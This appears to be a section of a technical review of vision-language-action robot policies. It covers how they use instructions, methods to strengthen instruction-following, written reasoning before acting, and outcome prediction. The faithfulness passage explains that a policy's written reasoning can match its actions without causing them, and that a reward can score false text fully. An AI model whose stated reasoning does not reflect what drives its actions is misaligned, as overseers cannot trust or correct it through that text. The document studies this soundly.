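- On the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the words, and action tokens then attend to the image tokens. This route can combine the name of an object with its position in the image.
- On the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the words themselves, without going through the image.

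Each condition had 200 trials with swapped objects, and the counts exclude cases where the arm might have reached the right object by going to a remembered place. The unmodified π₀.₅ policy reached the moved object 29 times, compared with 64 times when the direct pathway was blocked and zero when the grounding pathway was blocked. π₀.₅ was therefore already using the object's current position, but the direct pathway often overrode this information and sent the arm to the old place. Blocking either pathway in π₀ produced no reaches to the moved object.

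These are interventions on a working policy, which makes them stronger evidence than attention maps. But they also put the network in a condition absent from its training, so the exact counts may partly reflect the disruption. Even without the direct pathway, two thirds of the reaches missed the moved object.

π₀.₅ reached the correct object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes with the direct pathway blocked. In those scenes, the object is in the remembered place, so an ordinary test cannot show whether the remembered place or the object's actual place guided the arm.

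### What rewording shows

A policy that ignores its instruction should perform equally well when the wording changes. On the rewording tests in LIBERO-Plus, Xu and colleagues report success rates of 58.8% for π₀, 61.0% for π₀-FAST and 81.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, all far below the rates with the original wording. π₀ is thus more sensitive to phrasing than OpenVLA-OFT. Its performance also fell the most when Fang and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, while OpenVLA-OFT was less affected. Some robustness to rewording may simply come from making little use of the instruction.

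Another reason success after rewording is weak evidence of understanding is that a policy can handle most paraphrases well by matching each new sentence to the most similar one from training and repeating the associated movement. On a real arm, a policy that Chen and colleagues trained in the standard way succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with paraphrased instructions, but only 3 of 40 when the object was in a new position.

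Sensitivity can also depend on how much an instruction contains. Xu and colleagues tested the policy π₀.₅ on a real robot with two tasks, storing items from a table in a box and placing an object on a container. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task when it received the instructions separately, and substituting other nouns and verbs made almost no difference. When they joined the two instructions into one prompt, the policy almost always failed. It tried to put every object in the box, as the first task required, and did not move on to the second.

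### Strengthening the instruction while the robot runs

Counterfactual Action Guidance, which Fang and colleagues developed, makes a policy respond more strongly to its instruction without changing its parameters. The system computes one action chunk with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond. The robot executes

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

The term in brackets is the change that the instruction makes, and ω sets how much to amplify it. With ω = 1, the robot does what the policy would normally do with that instruction. Suppose the policy moves the gripper 0.8 cm to the right, towards the handle of the mug, when there is no instruction, and 0.4 cm to the right when the instruction is to grip the rim. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 0.8 + 1.5 × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.2 cm to the right.

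The chunk without an instruction can come from the same policy or from a second one trained only on images and actions. On LIBERO-CF, the first option raised π₀.₅'s success from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. With the second option, the share of trials in which the robot carried out the old task also fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. However, using a second policy nearly doubled memory use and raised the computing time per chunk from 80 to 133 milliseconds. OpenVLA-OFT gained little, reaching 2.1%. Amplifying the effect of an instruction cannot help much when that effect is close to zero, and the researchers note that it cannot supply a missing skill. Setting ω too high also makes the movements less accurate.

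The method amplifies the instruction's whole effect on the robot's actions, including any tendency to send the robot to a remembered place. Zhang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, tested the single-policy version on π₀.₅. After objects swapped places, the robot reached for the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21 without the method. In most of the other trials, it ended at the butter, which stood where the soup had been. Success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%, but they did confirm an improvement on LIBERO-CF.

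Their own method treats the two pathways separately. It modifies v, the output that π₀.₅'s action module uses at each flow-matching step to turn noise into commands:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d.

Here v_g is the change in v caused by the grounding pathway and v_d is the change caused by the direct one, each measured by blocking that pathway. With a set to 5 and b to 1, success on LIBERO's Object suite with swapped objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell only to 95.2%. The method depends on the policy already being able to find the named object. It made no difference for barbecue sauce, whose name produced little preference for the right object in π₀.₅'s attention.

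### Training the policy to use its instruction

Lian and colleagues changed the training objective so that it rewards actions that reveal the instruction. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

The term p(a | v) is the probability of an action given only the image. The other two compare how easy it is to guess the instruction with and without knowing the action. Dividing by p(a | v) and taking logarithms gives

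log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

If the robot would do the same thing whatever the instruction, knowing the action does not help to guess the instruction, and the right-hand side is zero. LangForce adds an approximation of this quantity to the usual training objective. It passes information from the VLM to the action module through 64 special tokens, which can attend only to the image in one branch and to both the image and the instruction in the other.

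LangForce approximates p(ℓ | a, v) only loosely, because it computes the approximation in the image-only branch, where the special tokens can contain no information about the action beyond what is in the image. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from the mechanism in the formula. The benefit is substantial in some tests. In the unfamiliar simulator, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with the special tokens alone accounting for about two points of the gain. When a real arm had to pick out one of four vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. On the RoboCasa tasks, where the scene alone mostly determines what to do, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%.

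A policy trained to depend more on words may depend less on the image. In tests by Xu and colleagues on LIBERO-PRO's Spatial suite, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time when the instruction named a different object, compared with 1% for π₀.₅. When the objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded 11% of the time and π₀.₅ 20%. LangForce also did worse than π₀.₅ on the other three suites.

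Xu and colleagues' own method, APT, first trains the action module without instructions, while the VLM stays frozen. They reason that once the module has learned all it can from images, it can improve further only by using the words, although this stage may seem to teach it to ignore them. In the second stage, they add new layers to the module, let it read the instruction, and train the whole policy. Their bound limits the improvement available in this stage to at most ε, so although the theory explains why the words might help, it doesn't explain why they should help much.

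The evidence for APT is mainly experimental. In simulated picking and placing, the researchers trained otherwise identical policies with and without the first stage. Adding that stage raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and π₀.₅ in 11.

The results on LIBERO-PRO are less settled. Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 27% for their best version and 11% for π₀.₅, but when Zhang and colleagues tested APT after objects had moved, it succeeded in 18.8% of trials, compared with 31.7% for π₀.₅. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions to the policy, and their π₀.₅ scores on changed tasks range from 11% to 53%, while Xu and colleagues report 0% or 1% on those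 tasks.

Task scrubbing, by Gerigk and colleagues, makes the image a less convenient source of information about which task to perform. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the average of the image tokens. The total loss is

L = L_action + w·L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error and w its weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error, but the training program reverses the sign of the correction before passing it to the part of the policy that processes images. That part therefore learns to make the classifier fail. The two keep adapting to each other, so the visual signs of the task keep changing while the instruction stays the same, and the policy comes to rely on the instruction.

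With the exchanged camera angles, scrubbing raised π₀'s success from 0% to 48% and stopped it from attempting the wrong task, with almost no loss under the original angles. On a real robot, one version of SmolVLA had learned to use a cup's colour and a towel in the background to choose where to put the cup. Scrubbing raised its success with mismatched cues from 0% to 100%. Scrubbing worked less reliably on π₀.₅. The model kept the shortcut in one of three training runs, and average success with the original angles fell from 66% to 45%.

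Every test of task scrubbing involved just two tasks, so nobody knows how well it would work with hundreds. The researchers also chose w for each model partly by how well the model did with mismatched cues. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut to expect would have no such test for choosing w.

Another option is to design the policy so that the instruction can affect the action module only after the system has matched its words to an object. In *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026), a planner turns the instruction into a short goal such as "grasp red block", and a second component compares that goal with a list of detected objects. The action module receives only the result of this comparison, not the instruction itself. If several objects match equally well, the robot can ask which one the person means. In Darabi and Trivedi's own test of ambiguous requests, the rate at which it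 asked rose from 9% to 81%.

### Demonstrations in which the words and the scene both matter

These methods all try to get more out of data in which the shortcut works. Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution and recommend collecting demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where only the instruction determines the task. Such scenes increase H(ℓ | v) in the bound, so a model that ignores the words fits the demonstrations less well.

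Chen and colleagues similarly tried to keep policies from moving to a remembered place by using demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements. They trained policies for a real arm on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or divided among four. With objects in positions that appeared in neither set, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. A third policy, for which each training update included a pair of demonstrations with the same instruction and different layouts, succeeded in 35. The difference barely showed in tests with paraphrased instructions, where all three policies succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials.

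The policy must also be able to tell the layouts apart. In simulation, the researchers first created new demonstrations by mirroring scenes from front to back. This changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right instead, or also shifting the objects, restored the success rate.

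## Reasoning written before the robot acts

A reasoning VLA first writes text, such as "the handle is on the right, so move right", and then produces an action chunk conditioned on that text. A policy that goes straight from an instruction to motor commands leaves no record of which object it selected or what it will do next. Developers hope writing the text first will improve the movement and let people check what the robot is about to do, though a method can provide either benefit without the other.

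### Adding reasoning text to demonstrations

Recordings of people steering a robot contain images and motor commands, but no reasoning. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) used other models to generate this reasoning afterwards in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their software annotated more than 2.5 million steps from the BridgeV2 dataset in seven days. The table shows the fields it filled in at each step, with text invented for the mug example.

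| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick up the mug by its handle | Gemini |
| Plan | Move to the handle, close the gripper, lift | Gemini |
| Subtask | Move to the handle | Gemini |
| Move | Move forward, right and down | The recorded movement |
| Gripper | [112, 140] | Image models and the recorded movement |
| Objects | Mug [120, 95, 180, 160] | An object detector |

For the "move" field, a program chose one of 729 set phrases based on which way the gripper moved over the next four steps. Google's Gemini received these phrases, the instruction and a description of the scene, and wrote a plan that fitted them. Gemini therefore reconstructed the reasoning after it had been given the robot's movements, so text and movement agree in most of the training data, whether or not the policy learns to use the text.

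Long tasks need fewer annotations if the robot writes only at key moments. In *OneTwoVLA*, Lin, Nai and colleagues (2025) listed the subtasks of each task in order and had Gemini 2.5 use 32 frames from each demonstration to find where each subtask ended. For a tomato-and-egg cooking task, people judged 81.5% of the marked intervals correct.

### Training on text and movement together

Most reasoning VLAs learn from a weighted sum of two errors:

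L = λ_text L_text + λ_action L_action, with L_text = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, o, ℓ).

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the annotated text, o is the camera images and the robot's state, and ℓ is the instruction. L_action is usually the flow-matching error. *Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingVLA, a model that also predicts images. In its main training stage, the text error has a weight of 1, the image error 2 and the action error 10. The text and action errors have different units, so the ratio of their weights does not measure their relative importance.

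Zawalski and colleagues' model outputs movements as tokens, so a single next-token prediction loss can train both its written reasoning and its movements. The model predicts about 350 tokens per step, of which only seven encode the movement.

The model also has to choose when to reason and when to act. In OneTwoVLA, it starts each step by producing one of two special tokens, one for reasoning and one for action. If it chooses reasoning, it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of progress and the next step. This text stays in its input until the model replaces it. If it chooses action, it produces a chunk of actions conditioned on the latest text. At key moments, the model is trained to reason if the text is out of date and to act otherwise. For example, once the fingers have closed on the mug, "close the gripper" is out of date, and the model should write "lift the mug" before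 it continues.

### The first gains, and a test with corrected text

Zawalski and colleagues compared their model with OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations. Averaged over a familiar and an unfamiliar camera position, the reasoning model succeeded in 65% of trials and OpenVLA in 37%. A version that wrote only about the task and its subtasks succeeded in 48%. Much of the gain therefore came from text about movements and positions.

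In a further test on the hardest tasks, where the model had succeeded 32% of the time, a person could interrupt each attempt once. The person typed a comment such as "the cup is tall", ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to match, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. The success rate rose to 80%. OpenVLA and the larger RT-2-X improved less when ChatGPT revised their instructions to include the same kind of correction.

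This is good evidence that the text could influence that robot's movements. It does not show how much the robot's own text contributed in ordinary runs, because the person supplied information the model had missed. The researchers also scored task success, not whether each movement followed the new text. They found that text and movement were often strongly correlated, but they caution that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

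### Which text helps

A written plan may not help a robot at all if it is the only reasoning the robot writes. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* tested each field of the written reasoning separately on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes indirect instructions and unfamiliar objects. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with a model that wrote no text. That model succeeded 19.0% of the time when trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations and 25.2% when trained on BridgeV2 first.

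| Text | Benchmark data only | With BridgeV2 | With BridgeV2 and reasoning dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path through the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Boxes around objects | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

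The differences of about a point may be noise, but text about movement clearly did better than text about goals. This makes sense because a phrase such as "move right" already contains part of the command the model must produce next. Goals and plans may still help when combined with movement text, since the full set of fields did best on the benchmark data.

The large losses came from inaccurate labels. On BridgeV2, automatic detectors supplied coordinates that could jump between nearly identical frames. Reasoning dropout, which leaves the reasoning text out of some training examples, prevented most of the loss. Adding more annotated datasets did not help this type of model. With four, success fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points on every part of VLABench.

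Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, let the model select its own training text. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, works in four steps:

1. Other models write seven kinds of text for each demonstration, and a program creates versions with random parts missing.
2. One model learns both to write text and then act, and to explain an action that it has already been shown.
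3. For each demonstrated action A in situation C, the model proposes several explanations Z. Each receives the weight w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A), where p is the probability of writing Z and then doing A, and q is the probability of proposing Z with A already known.
4. The program draws one explanation, favouring high weights, and trains a new policy on the chosen texts.

Suppose two explanations of a move toward the mug's handle each have q = 0.25. The model writes "the handle is on the right" with probability 0.20 and then moves correctly with probability 0.50, so the weight is 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.25 = 0.40. It writes "a plate is behind the mug" with probability 0.30 and then moves correctly with probability 0.10, so the weight is 0.30 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.12. The program picks the sentence about the handle 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.12) = 77% of the time.

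The researchers tested the resulting policies on a real arm and, to avoid delays, did not have them write anything. Each figure in the table pools 39 of these trials.

| Situation | Trained without text (%) | Trained on all seven kinds (%) | Trained on selected text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 62 | 90 | 90 |
| New target objects | 44 | 36 | 74 |
| Distracting objects or events | 54 | 64 | 77 |

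Training on all the reasoning text helped with familiar tasks but not with new target objects. The researchers suspect that a fixed template makes the policy attend to irrelevant features. In simulation, training on selected text halved the amount of text but raised success only slightly, from 78.6% to 79.5%.

### Rewarding text that leads to accurate movement

Reinforcement learning can also favour useful text without anyone specifying what it should contain. In RoboAlign, Kim and colleagues had a VLM write several different lines of reasoning for the same image, each followed by FAST tokens for the movement. The reward for each attempt is

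r = (r_f + r_a)/2,

where r_f is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The accuracy r_a is the number of action tokens that the model gets right before its first mistake, divided by the number in the demonstration. If the first six of eight tokens are correct, r_a is 0.75 and a correctly formatted answer earns 0.875. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

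After supervised training, a robot policy built on this VLM succeeded in 78.7% of LIBERO trials. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 examples raised this to 86.8%, and raised success on a real arm from 55.2% to 66.7%. When the researchers instead trained the VLM to imitate annotated reasoning in the style of Zawalski and colleagues, LIBERO success fell to 67.7%. They attribute the drop to forgetting and to poor transfer from BridgeV2, which supplied the training examples. The comparison tests how well such training prepares a VLM, so it doesn't show how well a robot performs when it writes out its reasoning before acting.

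The reward does not depend on whether the text is true, so a model can write a false or irrelevant sentence and still receive the full reward if the action tokens that follow are correct.

### The cost of waiting for text

The robot's surroundings can change while the model writes. On Ganai and colleagues' robot arm, a model that wrote all seven kinds of text needed more than five seconds per step, and writing only the selected text cut this to about three seconds. They observed that the delays often made objects slip from the gripper.

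Reusing text can save time. Zawalski and colleagues kept the higher-level text fixed for five steps, which made the robot 24% faster. Using one copy of the model to update the text while another controlled the arm made the robot 40% faster. Neither change lowered success in a small test of 25 trials. OneTwoVLA writes only at key moments, and it finished the tomato and egg task about as quickly as π₀, which writes nothing.

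A more drastic option is to train the model on the text but have the robot act without waiting for it. Lin and colleagues had argued that skipping the text makes a policy perform worse and limits its interaction with people. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on performance in *TacitVLA* by training pairs of models on the same data, text and loss. Each pair had one model whose action module could read the text the model had just written and one, called TacitVLA, whose action module could not.

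The two performed about equally well on all four benchmarks, three with robot arms and one with driving. TacitVLA produced its actions up to 3.4 times faster, and its success rate was up to 17.1 percentage points higher than a model trained without reasoning text. Learning to write the text evidently improved the VLM's internal representation of the scene, which the action module could use without reading the text. The researchers point out that a model writes its text from the same images and instruction that the action module already receives, so reading it back adds computation but no new information.

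Some tasks do need the text later. If a button must be pressed three times, the current image may not show how many times the robot has pressed it. For such tasks, TacitVLA keeps a list of past subtasks and writes the next entry while the arm is moving. The model trained without reasoning text had no such list, so part of its disadvantage on these tasks comes from lacking this memory.

### Plans that combine text and images

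Images can supply the exact positions that text leaves out. Before it acts, ThinkingVLA writes what should happen next, generates an image of the result, and writes how to achieve it. On five real tasks with 20 trials each, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that used only subtask text and 67% for one that used only an image. All versions did equally well at hanging up a cup, but on the longer task of preparing breakfast, the full model succeeded in 70% of trials and the text-only version in 45%.

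In *Thinking in Text and Images* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a model planned the whole task as a storyboard of captions and pictures before the robot moved. On LIBERO's ten longer tasks, the success rate was 37.7% without a storyboard, 62.0% with captions alone, 68.4% with pictures alone and 92.4% with both. The version without a storyboard was unusually weak, since VLA-0, another policy that doesn't use one, scores 87.6% on the same tasks. The benefit for a stronger policy may therefore be much smaller.

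The storyboard takes about ten seconds to generate, and the robot does not revise it. When the researchers displaced the gripper by 2 cm after planning, success fell only to 88.2%, because the policy still received live images. However, the plan can become useless if someone moves the mug, an object slips far, or the target was hidden at the start. These tests were all in simulation, where no one moves the objects unexpectedly.

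### Replacing text with paths or hidden states

Some researchers think language is poorly suited to controlling a robot arm. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that a step such as "move to the handle" can cover many action chunks, so it gives little information about the chunk the robot needs now. Their model instead computes a few lists of numbers that guide the movement. During training, a second copy of the model must be able to predict the action from the same numbers. The model's average success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 64%, compared with 58% for π₀.₅. Most of the gain came from tests that changed the objects' positions or the task.

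*ACoT-VLA* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) replaces written reasoning with a rough version of the movement. One module proposes a coarse path, and another combines this path with features from the VLM to produce the final commands. The system scores 98.5% on LIBERO, slightly above π₀.₅.

*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) still trains on text and images but gradually moves the reasoning into the network's internal numbers, called latent states, so the robot writes nothing when it runs. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) reports 98.3% success for latent reasoning and 78.8% for written reasoning when both were limited to about 144 milliseconds, which cut the written reasoning short. A policy with no reasoning succeeded 91.2% of the time in 92 milliseconds, so the result mainly shows that unfinished written reasoning leads to less success than no reasoning.

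People lose different information when a robot's reasoning takes the form of predicted images, coarse paths or latent states instead of text. When Zawalski and colleagues' robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its written reasoning showed that the model had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. A predicted image or a coarse path would have shown the arm heading for the hammer, but not why. People can't read latent states directly. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to recover facts such as the gripper's position from them, but they have to decide in advance what to look for. A person also can't correct a latent state by typing a sentence. These losses matter most if the text actually guides the robot.

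### Performance, agreement and faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. Text-action agreement is different from both. Each property needs its own test:

- To test whether reasoning improves performance, researchers compare success with and without it.
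- To test text-action agreement, they let the robot run normally and check whether it does what its text describes.
- To test faithfulness, they replace the text, keep the images and instruction the same, and check whether the action changes to match.

The robot that confused the hammer with the screwdriver failed because its text was wrong, even though its movement matched the text and the text may have been faithful.

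Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness for text with K steps, z₁ to z_K. A policy is faithful if, for every step k and every replacement z′_k,

p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z₁, …, z_{k−1}) = E[p(a | z_K)].

The left side is the probability of action a after an experimenter replaces step k with z′_k and leaves the observation o and the earlier steps unchanged. The "do" distinguishes this from a case in which the policy wrote z′_k itself. On the right side, E is the average over the steps that the policy writes after the replacement. If the experimenter replaces the last step, there are no later steps to average over, and the right side is p(a | z′_K).

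Suppose a robot's policy writes three steps before reaching for a mug: "the handle is on the right", "approach from the right" and "move right". If an experimenter changes the last step to "move left", a faithful policy moves the arm left, even though the image still shows the handle on the right. If the experimenter instead changes the first step to "the handle is on the left", a faithful policy rewrites the other two steps to match and again moves the arm left. If the arm moves right in either case, the policy is taking its direction from the image.

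The observation does not appear on the right side of the equation, so the last reasoning step must contain everything that the action depends on. This requirement is too strict for most robot arms. "Move right" does not specify how many centimetres to move, and a good policy should get the distance from the camera image. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but it lets them check each step against the one before. For robot arms, it is more practical to require only that the action follow the text's meaning and let the image supply the remaining details.

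Because interventions are hard to build into training, Foutter and colleagues train with a critic, Pinocchio, that scores whether the observation, text and action are consistent. They prove that a faithful policy always passes such checks if the checks are perfect. An unfaithful policy can also pass them all while computing its action in a way that bypasses the text.

### Perfect agreement with text that has no effect

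Imagine two robots that each reach for 100 mugs, half with the handle on the left and half with it on the right. Both write "move left" or "move right" based on the camera image. Robot A's action module receives the image but not the text. Robot B's action module takes the direction from the text and uses the image only to judge distance. An experimenter then repeats the trials with every "left" and "right" in the text swapped.

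| Result | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Movement matches the robot's own text | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Movement matches the swapped text | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Reaches the handle with its own text | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Reaches the handle with the swapped text | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The robots are indistinguishable until the experimenter changes the text. In symbols, robot A writes z = f(o) and acts by a = g(o), so

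p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | o)

for every replacement z′. The position of the handle causes both the sentence and the movement, which is why they always agree. A person could use robot A's text to predict its movements, as long as the text and the action keep interpreting the image the same way. But anyone who tried to stop a bad movement by rewriting the text would have no effect.

TacitVLA resembles robot A because Lu and colleagues prevented its action module from reading the text for the current action. If TacitVLA writes "pick up the mug" and then picks it up, that sentence did not cause the movement. On tasks that require memory, however, the sentence joins the list of past subtasks and can affect what the robot does next.

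## Predicting what an action will do and putting it into words

Reasoning text is mostly about what a robot should do next. If a system can also accurately predict the effects of a movement, it can write down what each of several possible movements would do and pick the best one before the arm moves.

### From a hundred plans to six sentences

FOREWARN, the system that Wu, Tian and colleagues built around their cup-grasping policy, leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among the movements it proposes:

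1. The policy generates 100 action plans for the current scene, some leading to the handle and others to the rim.
2. A clustering program groups similar plans and averages each group, leaving six candidates.
3. A world model compresses the current camera images into a latent state. It then predicts how this state would change over the 64 steps of each candidate. The system keeps 16 of the predicted states, because neighbouring ones are nearly identical.
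4. A fine-tuned VLM turns each sequence of predicted states into a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same VLM receives the instruction and the six sentences and picks one. The robot carries out the corresponding plan.

In symbols, the chosen plan is

a* = argmax_i R(T(f(z, aᵢ)), ℓ),

where z is the current latent state, f is the world model, T is the step that writes the sentence, and R is the VLM's judgment of how well that sentence fits the instruction ℓ. The VLM does not calculate R as a number. It answers a multiple-choice question.

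In the last step, the VLM receives each plan's sentence but not the plan itself. Swapping the chosen plan's sentence with another plan's would therefore make the robot carry out the other plan. The text controls which movement the robot makes but doesn't affect how the policy generates the movements.

The VLM is an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The researchers replaced its image-processing part with the world model and added one layer to convert latent states into the form the VLM uses for words. For training, they wrote descriptions of what happened in recordings of the robot. The VLM received the world model's prediction but had to reproduce the description of the real outcome, so it could also learn to correct for recurring errors in the predictions.

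### How accurate the sentences were

The researchers compared five ways of producing the descriptions. The table shows the share of each method's descriptions that matched what the robot did, in the cup task and in a task where the robot picked up a bag of chips.

| Model | Input | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama (FOREWARN) | Predicted latent states | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
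| Fine-tuned Llama | Latent states from the true future images | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Current images and the motor commands as text | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Predicted images | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | True future images | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

FOREWARN's descriptions were only three points less accurate than those based on the true future, so the world model's prediction errors seem to have reduced accuracy only slightly in this comparison. However, when the researchers analysed the components of the whole system, they traced its main failures to imprecise predictions by the world model, a problem made worse by the limited training data.

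Without the world model, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.37. This version learned from the same hand-written descriptions, and its prompt included hints on how to interpret the numbers, but it had to work out from the commands where the fingers would end up. The researchers also trained it at lower numerical precision and with a learning rate ten times smaller. Those differences may explain some of the 45-point gap, but the missing prediction probably explains more.

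GPT-4o had no special training for the task. Its score fell from 0.52 with true images to 0.35 with images predicted by the world model, which works at only 64 by 64 pixels. This drop measures how much the predicted images left out or got wrong. FOREWARN scored much higher with the same world model, which shows that the latent states contained enough information to describe the grasp, even though GPT-4o could not extract it from the images.

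When both models had access to what actually happened next, the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0.52. Wu, Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to fine-tuning, but the models and the form of their input also differed. GPT-4o is also old, and current models may describe such footage better.

The researchers judged the matches themselves. They report the size of the test set inconsistently, as both 50 and 30 recordings. The same three methods also ranked highest, in the same order, on an automatic similarity score.

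### Choosing a movement by its description

Accurate sentences should help the robot most when an instruction changes which movement is right, so the researchers tested each task with the instruction from training and with a new one. For the cup, the training instruction was to serve water to a guest, which calls for gripping the handle. The new one was a warning that the handle was covered with oil, which made it better to grip the rim. The third task was to put a fork in a bowl. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

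| Method | Cup, familiar | Bag, familiar | Fork, familiar | Cup, new | Bag, new | Fork, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| FOREWARN | 80 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| VLM chooses from latent states, with no sentences | 80 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Classifier labels latent states as success or failure | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Sentences written without a world model | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

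The classifier matched FOREWARN on familiar instructions but almost always failed on new ones. It had learned which outcomes counted as success under the old instructions and did not receive the new ones. The VLM that chose directly from latent states is a fairer comparison because it did receive the new instructions, but its success on the cup task still fell from 80% to 30%. Writing the outcome as a sentence apparently let FOREWARN's VLM apply what it had learned from text about oil, hygiene or fragile chips.

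In the oil test, the world model did not have to predict that the cup would slip, and it could not have done so because it had no information about the oil. It predicted an ordinary grip on the handle, and the VLM rejected that grip because of the warning in the instruction. Without that warning, nothing would have led FOREWARN to avoid a greasy handle.

These tests are small. The paper reports 20 trials per method, but its error bars are the size expected from 10. If only 10 were run, the difference between 70% and 60% would be a single trial. The gap between FOREWARN and the classifier on new instructions is too large to be explained by the small number of trials.

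In a separate test with 20 recordings per task, the system predicted whether a single plan would fail. It was right 83% of the time with familiar instructions and 75% with new ones. The world model's prediction was correct in 78% of cases and the written description in 80%, so the system must have reached some correct verdicts from a wrong prediction or description. A robot's correct warning that a grasp will fail is therefore weak evidence that its stated reason is right.

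FOREWARN can choose only among movements that the policy proposes. If all six candidates would knock the cup over, it still picks one of them. It also takes 3.7 seconds to choose a movement that lasts about four seconds, and it spends nearly all of the 3.7 seconds writing and comparing the sentences.

### Running the movement that carries out the plan

FOREWARN compares a predicted outcome with a person's instruction, while SEAL, the system in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), compares the predicted outcome with the robot's own plan. SEAL works with a reasoning VLA that the team built from π₀ and trained like OneTwoVLA, so the VLA writes down each step before acting.

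After training on LIBERO's ten longer tasks, the robot wrote correct plans for them 100% of the time, so checking the text would have revealed nothing wrong. It completed 92% of the trials, and most of its failures came from movements that did not carry out the plan. For example, it might write that it needs to pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese instead.

SEAL adds a check after the model writes each new step:

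1. The model generates ten different sequences of actions for the step. A sequence ends when the model is ready to write again, so the lengths vary.
2. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences, one each.
3. As each sequence finishes, GPT-4o compares images of the starting scene and the result with the written step. It answers whether the step succeeded.
4. The robot uses the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

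The researchers trained the models in the next table on annotated demonstrations of 100 LIBERO tasks. Each figure is the percentage of successful trials, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | π₀ | Reasoning VLA | Reasoning VLA with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
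| New camera view and background | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16 | 38 | 53 |

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With ten attempts, p = 0.2 gives 89%, while p = 0.02 gives only 18%. Selection can make success routine on a step that the policy sometimes gets right, but it helps little on one that the policy almost never gets right. Among the new combinations, for example, SEAL raised success at putting cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket from 30% to 82%, but success with milk and tomato sauce rose only from 2% to 4%. When the researchers trained the model on just ten tasks, SEAL did not help with new combinations.

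An earlier selection method, V-GPS, learns from robot data to score short action chunks by how promising they are. With π₀, it succeeded on 16% of the new combinations, no better than π₀ alone. In one example, its scores kept rising although the robot was making no progress on the task. GPT-4o could check unfamiliar combinations because each written step was still an ordinary sentence about picking something up or putting it down.

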